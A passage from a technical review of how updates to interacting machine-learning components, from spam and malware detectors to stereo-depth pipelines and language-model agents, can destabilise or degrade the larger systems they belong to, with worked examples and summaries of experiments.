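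Narang and colleagues also had a condition for convergence, but it summarises all the influences in one number. In the simple case that Mahrous and Di Pietro use for comparison, where each learner chooses a single number and uses squared loss, the square root of the sum of the squared influences must be below 1. If four components form a ring and each moves the next by up to 0.6, this value is √(4 × 0.36) = 1.2, so the older condition gives no guarantee. But a disturbance travelling round the ring shrinks by at least 40 per cent at every step, and the spectral radius is 0.6, which satisfies the matrix condition. With 100 learners in a ring, the older condition would require each influence to be below 0.1, while the matrix condition still allows anything below 1. In this simple case the matrix condition is never stricter than the older one, which makes it more useful for systems where each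 component affects only a few others.

The theorem assumes that every loss is strongly convex in its owner's own settings, that the influences have fixed upper limits, and that the settings can take any value. In the basic version, all learners also retrain at the same time and each finds its exact best choice. Large neural networks do not generally have strongly convex losses, so the result applies to them only as an analogy. Farina and Perdomo prove a weaker result without most of these assumptions. If each owner uses a learning method that does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have, a random draw from the history of joint deployments is approximately stable, although the individual versions may continue to change.

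### Above the threshold

When the spectral radius is above 1, the guarantee no longer applies. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that no general guarantee could replace it, by constructing systems in which every learning method does badly. The world is in one of two hidden states, and each learner has to work out which from noisy signals and its own past actions. The stable points for the two states are far apart on opposite sides of zero, so a learner that favours the wrong state incurs extra loss in every round. The noise makes the states hard to tell apart. For a limited number of rounds, expected excess loss therefore grows at least in proportion to time, whatever method the learners use.

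Sharing information would not help in these systems, since the proof also covers a single learner that sees all the signals. However, the proof covers at most 50 rounds at a spectral radius of 1.01 and only five at 1.1, because the constructed noise gets weaker as the spectral radius rises, so the result is least informative about the most strongly coupled systems. Mahrous and Di Pietro state that some systems above the threshold may still be learnable, and that a spectral radius above 1 "does not diagnose instability".

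### A worked detection-response loop

A security response can change a detector's training data by removing attacks from it. In the email service, 100 of each day's 10,000 messages are harmful. If the service refuses 90 of these as soon as the sender's computer connects, and keeps no copy, only 10 of the remaining 9,910 messages are harmful, and the harmful share of the training data falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same problem in lending, where a bank that uses a model to choose borrowers later has repayment records only for the loans it approved.

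If a message's wording is 200 times as common in harmful mail as in harmless mail, a detector trained on all the mail would give it odds of 200 to 99 of being harmful, or a probability of 67 per cent. A detector trained only on the mail left after the refusals would give it odds of 200 to 990, or 17 per cent, assuming that the refused messages were typical of harmful mail. This lower figure is correct while the refusals continue. If the service stops refusing so many connections, the figure becomes far too low, and the detector will let attacks through until its owner retrains it.

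The following loop turns this mechanism into a calculation. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe any real system. Measure the detector's sensitivity and the response's strictness in points above or below their stable values. Each round, both owners retrain at once:

strictness next round = k × sensitivity now

sensitivity next round = −g × strictness now

In the first equation, a more sensitive detector raises more alerts, and the response team takes this as a sign of heavier attack and becomes stricter. The second equation has a minus sign because a stricter response blocks more attacks before anyone stores them, which leaves less training data and makes the retrained detector less sensitive.

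If the response team stops updating the response, the detector moves to −g times the current strictness at its next retraining and then stays there. The response settles just as quickly if the detector stops changing. An owner who tests either part while the other is held fixed will therefore find nothing wrong.

The table shows what happens when both parts retrain. The detector starts 10 points too sensitive. Each cell gives the detector's deviation, then the response's. In a half step, an owner moves halfway to the new best setting. The last column replaces −g with +g.

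| Round | k = 0.9, g = 0.9, full steps | k = 1.2, g = 0.9, full steps | k = 1.2, g = 0.9, half steps | k = 1.2, plus g = 0.9, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10, 0 | +10, 0 | +10, 0 | +10, 0 |
| 1 | 0, +9 | 0, +12 | +5, +6 | +5, +6 |
| 2 | −8.1, 0 | −10.8, 0 | −0.2, +6 | +5.2, +6 |
| 3 | 0, −7.3 | 0, −13.0 | −2.8, +2.9 | +5.3, +6.1 |
| 4 | +6.6, 0 | +11.7, 0 | −2.7, −0.2 | +5.4, +6.2 |

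With full steps, the system cycles every four rounds. An over-sensitive detector produces an over-strict response, which produces an under-sensitive detector, then a lax response, then an over-sensitive detector again. Two rounds multiply any deviation by −kg, so the swings change in size by a factor of √(kg) per round. They shrink by 10 per cent a round when k and g are both 0.9, but if k rises to 1.2 and g stays at 0.9, they grow by about 4 per cent a round and double in about 18 rounds.

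Half steps stabilise the loop even when k is 1.2. The swings then shrink by about 28 per cent a round, faster than with k = 0.9 and full steps. With full steps, each owner reacts fully to a situation that the other owner is about to reverse. A half step keeps part of the old setting, which reflects the opposite phase of the cycle, so the errors partly cancel. Half steps are close to the best choice here, but any step up to about 96 per cent of the way would make the swings shrink.

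This does not work if the two effects reinforce each other, as they can when a detector learns from the quarantine. A stricter response then adds examples labelled malicious and makes the next detector more sensitive, so g has a plus sign. The half steps have no opposite phase to average out, and both deviations grow by about 2 per cent a round in the long run. Smaller steps would only slow this growth.

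The reflexivity matrix records the sizes of k and g but not their signs. Its spectral radius is √(1.2 × 0.9), or about 1.04, whether the effects oppose or reinforce each other, yet half steps fix only the opposing loop. Some systems above the threshold even converge with full steps. Suppose each component also reacts to its own last setting:

sensitivity next round = 0.6 × sensitivity − 0.6 × strictness

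strictness next round = 0.6 × sensitivity + 0.6 × strictness

Every number in the reflexivity matrix is 0.6, and the spectral radius is 1.2. But the overall deviation (the square root of the sum of the two squared deviations) shrinks by 15 per cent every round, because one of the four influences is negative and the effects partly cancel. The matrix condition has to allow for the worst combination of signs, so deviations can still shrink when the spectral radius is above 1, although the condition no longer guarantees it.

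Mahrous and Di Pietro mention another form of caution, a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference version of the model. In the worked loop, with squared loss and a penalty of suitable strength, each owner would choose the point halfway between the reference setting, rather than the current one, and the new best setting. This halves both influences and reduces the spectral radius to 0.52, so it stabilises the reinforcing loop as well. However, the penalty generally also moves the stable point. If the reference version is out of date, the owners will end up with settings that are partly out of date too.

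### How large updates lead to chaos

The size of the update step is also the key factor in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022). Several learners predict the same outcome, and their predictions push it in the opposite direction. One of the paper's motivating examples is a group of hedge funds that forecast prices and then move them by trading on the forecasts. A fund's influence corresponds to its capital. The sum of all learners' influences is the collective influence, L.

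Each learner keeps a set of weights that add up to 1. In every round, it increases the weights that would have reduced its error and decreases the others, by an amount that depends on its learning rate. The model's stable point is unique under mild conditions, and it gives the lowest total loss, so the only open question is whether the updates converge to it.

With two input features and identical learners, a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole system. In the paper's numerical example, it follows this rule:

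next p = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(α(p − 0.7))), where α = 20 × learning rate × (1 + L).

At p = 0.7, the exponent is zero and p stays the same. The rule lowers p when it is above 0.7 and raises it when it is below, by an amount that depends on α. Suppose L is 14 and p starts at 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.01, p goes to 0.53, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.69 and settles at 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05, it goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34. Each update moves p towards 0.7, but most overshoot it. p stops settling at 0.7 when the learning rate reaches about 0.032. At that rate, the correction to a small error is twice the size of the error, so p lands equally far away on the other side of 0.7.

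Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed learning rate, a large enough collective influence makes the two-feature system chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense. This means there is an uncountable set of starting points for which the paths from any two come arbitrarily close together again and again, but always separate again. They prove this by finding a starting point from which p first rises and two rounds later has fallen below its starting value. A rule of this kind that allows such a path must also have a cycle of length three, which implies chaos by a theorem of Li and Yorke.

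A system can be chaotic in this sense even if almost all starting points lead to a regular cycle, because the chaotic set can be very thin. But the paper's simulation with a learning rate of 0.05 looks irregular, and it stays irregular when the learners estimate their updates from small samples. With small enough learning rates, the simulated system converges despite the same sampling noise.

The theorem also holds for a single learner, and identical learners that start from the same point behave like one learner with their combined influence, so the proof does not depend on competition between learners. The number of owners still matters because each new owner adds influence. If L rises from 14 to 29, the largest safe learning rate halves from about 0.032 to 0.016. An owner who kept a learning rate of 0.02 would have been safe before the rise but part of an unstable system after it.

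### Chaos in attack and defence

Swings can also arise when neither side retrains. Zheng, Lu and Xu (2016), in *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena*, model a network in which malware spreads from compromised computers to secure ones, while a defensive program spreads from secure computers to compromised ones and cleans them. The paper points to a real precedent in Welchia, a worm that tried to remove another worm called Blaster. For each computer,

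rate of change in the probability of being secure = f × (probability compromised) − g × (probability secure).

Here f is the strength of the defence and g is the strength of the attack. Both depend on x, the share of the computer's neighbours that are secure.

Some choices of f and g give the network two possible outcomes. In one example with 2,000 computers, the defence eventually cleans every computer if more than half are secure at the start, and loses all of them if fewer than half are. A team could therefore reverse the final result by cleaning a few machines by hand before releasing the defensive program.

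The example that leads to chaos uses f = 4x − 4x² and g = ν²(x − ½)², where ν sets the strength of the attack. When ν is 3, the network settles with 70 per cent of computers secure. At about 3.8, this balance becomes unstable and regular swings begin, a change called a Hopf bifurcation. As ν rises further, the swings take two cycles to repeat, then four, and so on. Above 5, the system is chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring the network's current state grows exponentially, making long-range prediction impossible.

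Changing the network can have the same effect. With ν fixed at 6 and separate networks for attack and defence, Zheng and colleagues deleted connections that the malware used, as a defender might well do. The system became chaotic after they deleted more than 36 per cent. It recovered later, as they added connections back. In this model, a measure that looks helpful by itself can leave the defender unable to predict what will happen.

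These results come from mathematics and simulation, not observations of real networks. The chaotic example also breaks one of the paper's own requirements, that the attack strength be zero when all of a computer's neighbours are secure, since none of them could then launch an attack. In the example, the attack is strongest when the neighbours are all secure or all compromised, and zero when exactly half are secure. The example shows that equations of this type can produce chaos, but not whether they would do so with realistic attack and defence strengths. The paper leaves validation of its models to future work. Xu (2020), in *Cybersecurity Dynamics*, explains that researchers usually assume the parameters of such models, and then need data to estimate them and check the assumptions.

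### What the models leave out

Real settings have limits, so a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot keep swinging by larger amounts. Suppose the response in the worked loop can move at most 12 points from its stable value. With k = 1.2 and full steps, the swings stop growing after the first round, and the detector alternates forever between being 10.8 points too sensitive and 10.8 points not sensitive enough. The linear model correctly predicts that the loop will not settle, but it does not predict the size of the final swings, which determines how many attacks get through.

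Owners also rarely retrain their components at the same moment. If the detector and the response in the worked loop retrain in turn, each full cycle multiplies the deviation by −kg. With k = 1.2, the swings grow by 8 per cent per cycle, compared with 4 per cent when both retrain together. The boundary between shrinking and growing swings stays at kg = 1 in this simple case, but larger systems with changing schedules need other methods. Mahrous and Di Pietro treat the matrix as fixed from round to round and leave changing influences to future work.

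People may notice a problem and step in. A team that sees its alerts swing from month to month can freeze one component, and in the worked example the other then settles at its next retraining. But a manager who relaxes the rules after every quiet month and tightens them after every busy one becomes another component of the loop. None of these models includes people who watch the whole system.

The largest practical obstacle is that owners seldom know how strongly the models influence one another. Each number in the reflexivity matrix describes how one model's best settings would change if another owner deployed something different, and ordinary operating records do not show this directly. A new phishing campaign might lead both detector owners to change their models in the same week, which would look like one model influencing the other. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore treat measurement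 as a problem of separating cause from coincidence, and they leave it to future research to test whether an estimated spectral radius predicts real instability. An owner could get a clean estimate by deliberately changing one component, holding the others fixed and watching how their best settings move. In the worked loop with g = 0.9 and full steps, the estimate would have to be quite precise, since the swings die out if k is 1.0 and grow if it is 1.2.

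## Experiments: replacing one model in a larger system

The most direct way to find out how an update affects a system is to replace one model, follow a fixed procedure for the others, and measure the whole system. Wu and colleagues did this with a system that detects cars and pedestrians, to check whether the self-defeating improvements in their toy examples also occur in realistic software.

### Better disparities, worse car detection

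The system works from pairs of photographs that two cameras, mounted side by side, took of the same street scene. The photographs come from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. An object appears in a slightly different position in each photograph. The difference in pixels, called the disparity, is large for nearby objects and small for distant ones. One model estimates the disparity at every pixel, and a fixed formula converts it to a distance:

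depth = C / disparity,

where C depends on the cameras. The result is a three-dimensional cloud of points. A car detector and a pedestrian detector use the cloud and the photographs to draw boxes around what they find.

The old disparity model was trained to minimise depth error, and the new one to minimise disparity error. Suppose C is 400. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. An estimate that is one pixel too low places the near object about 26 centimetres too far away and the distant one about 7 metres too far. Training on depth error therefore puts more weight on accuracy for distant objects, while training on disparity error counts a one-pixel error equally at every distance. Wu and colleagues judged both versions by disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21 with the new model, but the old model might have done better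 on depth error.

They then retrained detectors of two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the new output. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and predicts fewer false boxes. The last column gives the scores with perfect disparities.

| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
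|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got slightly worse. On pedestrians, Point-RCNN lost almost seven points and Frustum PointNet stayed the same, but Frustum PointNet's score for boxes seen from above fell from 50.49 to 48.29.

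For cars, the likely cause is a loss of useful information, which counts as upstream error in the decomposition. The new model lowered disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 for points within 20 metres but raised it from about 1.1 to 1.2 for points farther away, and most of the cars are fairly far away. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, for example by comparing scores for near and distant cars.

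The same explanation cannot account for the pedestrian results, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But the detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier points from the distant ones had made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they retrained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model outperformed the old one, scoring 34.20 against 30.53 with Point-RCNN and 46.14 against 44.10 with Frustum PointNet. Leaving out the distant pedestrians removed the harm, which is much stronger evidence for the explanation than its plausibility alone. The fault lay in the downstream model or its training, although the experiment does not separate the two downstream errors in the decomposition.

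With the old disparities, leaving out the distant pedestrians had lowered Point-RCNN's score from 34.42 to 30.53. The update and this repair together only brought it back to 34.20, about where it started. Frustum PointNet did benefit, with its score rising from 43.02 to 46.14.

The car detectors lost only 0.9 to 1.2 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Both designs got worse from both viewpoints, which is some evidence that the loss is real, but all four comparisons use the same two disparity models and test scenes. Retraining with another random seed might change the result. The seven-point loss for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance.

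Perfect disparities would raise every score in the table by 19 to 29 points, so the detectors generally benefit from better disparities. This update hurt them because it made the disparities more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range. The owner of the disparity model could have seen this by measuring the model's error separately at each distance, much as Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates for each type of attack.

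### Correcting one model by hand

Wu and colleagues retrained the downstream models before measuring them. In practice, an updated model often has to run for a while with downstream models that haven't been retrained. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied this situation in the captioning system that reported a blender on a cake.

The researchers had no better models to install, so they paid online workers to simulate them. For 1,000 photographs, workers corrected the output of one model, and the rest of the system then ran on the corrected output. Workers could add or remove objects and activities in the first model's word list, strike out candidate sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or choose the best of the ranking model's top ten captions. In other tasks, workers rated the final captions.

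| Correction | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Candidate sentences | 59.3% |
| Final choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All of these | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped. The system's designers had expected better image recognition to help most, but improving the final choice of caption helped more. A better choice could not fix every caption, because workers found a suitable one among the top ten for only about 81 per cent of the photographs.

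Correcting the activities brought none of the improvement one would expect from a more accurate word list. The fall from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent is only seven photographs in 1,000, too few to establish that the corrections did harm. The language model has no access to the photograph and composes sentences that resemble its training data. Given an accurate but unusual combination of words, it could produce captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting the whole word list also slightly lowered the ratings for language and common sense, and it made some previously satisfactory captions worse.

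The components were entangled, in that corrections could backfire on particular photographs, but on average the gains roughly added up. Correcting the word list, the sentences and the final choice separately raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5. Making all the corrections together raised it by 29.1 points.

The simulation changed the image model's confidence scores as well as its accuracy. It replaced them with the workers' level of agreement, a kind of score the language model had never trained on, which may account for some of the damage. A real update could cause the same problem, as in the email example, where the combiner had come to rely on inflated scores for harmless PDFs.

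### Counting the new errors

The share of satisfactory captions does not show how many good captions an update spoiled. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measured such losses in several types of model. They used two measures:

- Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.
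- Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made.

Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and a new one gets 85 right, with five negative flips. Trust compatibility is high, at 75/80, or about 94 per cent. But error compatibility is 10/15, or 67 per cent, so a third of the errors users now see are new to them. Other components may have rules for handling only the old errors.

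Srivastava and colleagues first retrained a simple credit-risk model on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting point and the order of the training examples. Over 25 trials, accuracy averaged 70.5 per cent, trust compatibility 94.5 per cent and error compatibility 78.3 per cent. The two compatibility figures are not quite consistent, since by the paper's definitions trust compatibility implies about 77 new errors among the 1,973 test cases and error compatibility about 126. On either figure, retraining on the same data changed which customers the model got wrong. Across many pairs of models, the cases whose result changed came from a pool of about 800, or 40 per cent of the test set.

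Further experiments gave the new model more data, some of it mislabelled. In one, an image classifier's training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, but some of the added cars were labelled "truck" and some of the added trucks "car". With 30 per cent noise in these labels, the new model was more accurate overall and on cars and trucks separately, but a noticeably larger share of its errors were new. Above 40 per cent noise, accuracy on cars and trucks fell while overall accuracy still rose.

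Checking each class separately can also miss a problem. In a test with film reviews, the researchers reversed some of the positive and negative labels on comedies. At noise levels between 40 and 47 per cent, the updated model was better on both positive and negative reviews but worse on comedies. An owner who did not split the test by genre would have seen only improvements. At 47 per cent noise, comedies made up 59.5 per cent of the negative flips, compared with 20 per cent without noise, so an owner could have found the problem by examining the flips.

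In the example closest to security, a character reader feeds a fraud check. A company keeps a list of fake names such as "G00gle" and "Nlke" and looks for them on scanned receipts. The researchers trained the reader on 4,960 images of characters, then on 24,800, with a quarter of the labels swapped between "o" and "0" and between "i" and "l". Accuracy rose from about 64 to 77 per cent, but the new version misread 11 per cent of the characters the old one had read correctly. That is roughly 1,240 errors fixed and 440 introduced across the 6,200 test images.

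The new errors fell on characters that the fraud check needed. Accuracy dropped from 89 to 10 per cent on the digit 0, from 77 to 17 per cent on lower-case "l", and from 79 to 21 per cent on capital "Z", whose labels nobody had swapped. By multiplying the accuracies for single characters, Srivastava and colleagues calculated that the chance of misreading "Nlke" would rise from 55 to 86 per cent, and of misreading "G00gle" from 85 to 99 per cent. They did not run a fraud-detection system, and the old reader would have been a poor basis for one, since it already misread "G00gle" most of the time. Still, the calculation shows how an update can raise a model's own test score by 13 points while nearly disabling a system that depends on it.

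The user of a model's output may also be a person. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the measure of trust compatibility, describes a game in which an AI system advised online workers whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice and earned nothing for ignoring advice. To make money, they had to learn which kinds of object the system got wrong. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the system's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent for some workers. When the updated system made errors on objects that it used to get right, these workers did worse than those whose system had not changed. Some of this loss was temporary and came from having to relearn when to trust the system.

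### Language models in larger systems

These studies predate the systems that companies now build from language models. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 replace one model in such a system and measure the effect on the whole system, and several of those are side results in papers on other topics.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and runs its commands. *AgentSPEX* (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 in two agents and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The success rate of mini-SWE-agent fell from 76.8 to 75.6 per cent, and that of Live-SWE-agent fell from 78.0 to 71.2 per cent.

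The loss of 1.2 points is six problems, which could easily be chance. If the two versions gave different results on 40 problems, a difference of about six in either direction would be normal. A loss of 34 problems is much less likely to be chance, but part of the evidence for the older model's 78.0 per cent comes from the developers of Live-SWE-agent. *AgentSPEX* also presents a competing way to build agents and uses these results to argue that conventional agents depend too closely on one model version.

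A result from AstaBench, a benchmark for research agents, gives the pattern some further support. According to *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research groups, putting a newer frontier model into existing agents modestly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised agents worse. This makes sense if developers had tuned the specialised agents more closely to the old model.

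A new model can break a system by giving a good answer in an unexpected form. In a small manual test of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Software that expected the usual format could fail on either, although the researchers did not test this with a downstream system. They also saw Sonnet 4 pass all the tests of a database function one day and fail one the next, and suspected that the vendor had silently changed the model. With so few trials, random variation in the model's output could also explain the difference.

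Prompt wording can affect how many correct answers an update loses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) replaced language models that judge whether a search result is relevant, and kept the prompts the same. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgements, while going back would have lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's. The upgrade was clearly worthwhile despite some negative flips. A different prompt produced much higher losses for nearly all the model families.

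Many systems answer questions in two stages. A retriever finds relevant documents, and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from them. A better retriever usually improves the answers. In *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a study of documents that mix text and tables, the share of correct numerical answers from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 25.1 to 28.2 per cent with a better retriever and to 35.0 per cent with ideal documents. Replacing the generator with GPT-5.4 added another six or seven percentage points on the same documents. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) also found that better retrieval generally helped, although the most elaborate configuration was not always the best.

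A better retriever does not always produce better answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, small enough to run on a local device. A new model for matching questions with documents raised the retriever's precision from 0.270 to 0.396, but the answers contained no more of the key facts than before. The small model that generates the answers did best when it was given no documents.

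In *OpenRAG* (2025), retrievers that scored better on search tests tended to lead to better answers to factual questions. But on PubHealth, a set of health claims, and ARC, a set of science questions, retrievers with lower search scores gave the best results with the same Llama 3 generator. A document can match a question well without helping a particular generator answer it, which resembles the mismatch between the disparity model's test and the car detector's needs.

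Such a mismatch can also occur without separate ownership, even when the parts are trained jointly. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) compared methods that train both parts together. On two data sets, one method found better documents than a simpler one but produced worse answers.

An agent's stored notes can stay in use after the model that wrote them is replaced. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), Goyal and Ray ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments. They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes that a model could not have learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each stored the histories in several formats, then answered questions from both its own store and the other model's.

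When Qwen and Llama took over each other's free-form notes, one model's accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.28, compared with using their own notes. With a rigid database format, accuracy hardly changed. Differences in the quality of the notes could explain most of the large shifts, even if neither model misunderstood the other's notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6 per cent of the necessary facts and Llama's only 64.5 per cent. Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray had predicted an average loss of more than five points across the two swaps, as a share of the score with the model's own notes, but the data did not support this.

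They also tested an upgrade from version 1.0 to version 1.5 of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that a program can find similar passages. Both versions produce vectors of the same length, so a database can mix them without an error message. Converting every stored passage to the new version raised accuracy by 11.90 points, while converting only half raised it by 4.96. The half-finished migration gave less than half of the benefit, but an owner who looked only for falling accuracy would not have noticed.

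In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a customer-service agent with four modules, each a separate call to a language model. The modules rewrite the customer's request, make a plan, choose a tool and write the reply. Yoon and Kim replaced each module's output with a stronger model's answer and found that the tool chooser contributed most to failures. They then tried to improve one module at a time by adding five corrected examples to its instructions.

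The table shows the change in the paper's failure index, which adds up the severity of the errors that an AI judge found in the four modules, so lower is better. For scale, the average index was 1.87 when the agent's first action was correct and 4.69 when it was wrong.

| Language model | Examples for the tool chooser | Examples for the request rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
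| Qwen3-32B | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

Helping the tool chooser, the module that caused the most trouble, made two of the three agents worse. Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the tool chooser's usual mistakes, so that corrections disturbed them. But these modules were prompted, not trained on one another's output, and it is unclear how they would have adapted. The examples may instead have made the tool chooser worse. Directly supplying correct tool choices lowered the index by about 2.0 for GPT-4o mini, so the rest of that agent could make good use of correct decisions. For Qwen3-32B, the examples also came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, which may have differed from Qwen's usual ones.

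Upgrading the tool chooser's language model, the only real model swap in the study, made almost no difference. This suggests that the result is better evidence about adding examples to prompts than about updating models. The tests also covered only the agent's first action on 111 tasks, with a single arrangement of modules.

### Good updates that look useless

Testing one replacement at a time can also lead owners to reject updates that would help if made together. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) built a two-step system that finds an entry in a long table and then solves the small sum it contains. The sum includes a tricky comparison, whether 10.9 is greater than 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but failed the sum, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the sum but often found the wrong entry. The system got 0 per cent of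 the questions right with Claude in both steps, 30 per cent with Gemini in both, and 100 per cent with Claude first and Gemini second.

Suppose the system starts with GPT-4o mini in both steps, as in one of the paper's comparisons. Replacing either model alone does not improve the final answers, so two owners who each test their own replacement on the whole system will both keep GPT-4o mini. Testing each part separately works better here, because it shows that Claude is good at finding entries even while the other step still spoils the answer.

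Chen and colleagues observe that a system's performance often rises as any one module improves, provided the others stay fixed. Their method for picking a model for each module relies on this assumption. On six tasks, including programming and fact-checking, the method beat the best system that used one of the ten candidate models for every module, by 5 to 70 percentage points. The largest gains came from two artificial tasks designed around models' particular weaknesses, and the gains on the other four were 5 to 11 points. These results fit the earlier suggestion that most updates do no harm, but they do not prove that every improvement helps, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions sometimes fail.

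### One change at a time

Replacing one model while controlling the rest is a good way to identify a cause. If the car detector gets worse when only the disparity model and the resulting retraining have changed, the new disparities are the most likely cause. The cause is harder to identify in a live system, where the traffic, the users and several other models might have changed in the same week.

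A fuller design would measure the system with the old model, with the new model before retraining the other components, and with the new model after retraining them. The second measurement shows what users experience immediately after an update, and the third shows whether retraining repairs the damage. Wu and colleagues report results only with retrained detectors, while Nushi and colleagues left the other captioning models unchanged, so neither study shows how much of the immediate harm retraining would remove.

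Changing one part at a time also leaves most combinations untested, so it can miss both good and bad ones. If each of four components has an old and a new version, there are 16 possible systems. Starting from the old system and replacing each component in turn covers only five of them. In Chen and colleagues' example, Claude and Gemini worked perfectly together, but testing only the three systems with GPT-4o mini in one or both steps would not have shown this.

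None of these experiments uses a representative sample of the updates made to real systems, so they cannot show what share of updates does harm. They also use fixed test cases, whereas attackers would send more of the inputs that a new version misses.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) is a rare experiment with repeated updates. It put software for robot-like agents through six rounds of upgrades and repeated the sequence with 15 random seeds. When the system accepted every upgrade without checks, its rate of activating unsafe versions reached 100 per cent by the fourth round. However, the researchers had deliberately built faults into many of the candidate upgrades (24 of the 42 in their screening test). The experiment shows how bad updates can accumulate, but not whether problems would also accumulate if each update had passed its owner's tests.

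## Experiments: detectors that learn from machine-made labels

Experiments on malware detection also involve repeated updates, but the researchers do not plant the faults. The detectors produce some of the labels for their own next round of training, so a mistake in one round can become a training example in the next.

### Why detectors age and labels come late

A detector for Android apps uses features such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. It learns which features tend to accompany malicious behaviour, but these change over time, which researchers call concept drift, because malware authors disguise their code and developers of harmless apps start using new operating-system functions. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder (2026) distinguish between new malware families, new variants of known families and shifts in the overall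 mix of apps. New families are common. For *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) collected Windows malware from March to December 2024, and in each month after the first, 27 to 50 per cent of the families were new compared with the month before.

In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) trained a malware detector on Android apps from 2019 and tested it on apps from July 2020 to December 2021. The detector used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. It missed 65.6 per cent of the malicious apps without updates and 41.2 per cent with monthly retraining on correct labels.

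Correct labels are slow to obtain. A sandbox, which runs a suspicious file in isolation and records what it does, cannot keep up with the number of files that arrive each day, and there are too few human analysts to fill the gap. The detector predicts a label for every new file immediately, so researchers use some of these predictions as training labels, which they call pseudo-labels.

Retraining a model on its own predictions can work if the data change slowly. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that rotate gradually around a centre. After three steps, the original boundary between the groups puts most points on the wrong side. But a model that retrains at every step can follow the rotation, because most of its predictions are still right each time. The theorem that the paper cites offers weaker support than this example suggests, because its upper limit on the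 error at least doubles with every update. After 12 monthly updates, the limit is more than 8,000 times its starting value and rules out almost nothing.

### A pool that updates itself

*DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) is an Android malware detector that needs no human labels after its initial training. It contains a pool of five linear models. Each model gives every feature a weight and scores an app by adding up the weights of the app's features. The models learn online, meaning they can adjust their weights after a single new app without going back to the old data.

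The system handles each new app in four steps, which *DroidEvolver Self Evolving Android Malware Detection System (Seminar 4.2)* (2024), a set of seminar notes, outlines:

1. Each of the five models scores the app.
2. The system compares the app with a batch of earlier apps to which the same model gave the same label. If the app does not fit in with them, the system treats the model as ageing and the app as drifting.
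3. The other models, which count as "young", take a weighted vote. The result is the system's verdict on the app.
4. The system uses this verdict as a pseudo-label to update the ageing models. It also adds newly encountered features to its feature set.

If the system finds no drift, all five models vote.

Xu and colleagues trained the pool on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. They reported an F1 score of 95.27 per cent, which fell by an average of 1.06 per cent a year. F1 combines the share of malicious apps that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is high only if both are high.

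### What the balanced data concealed

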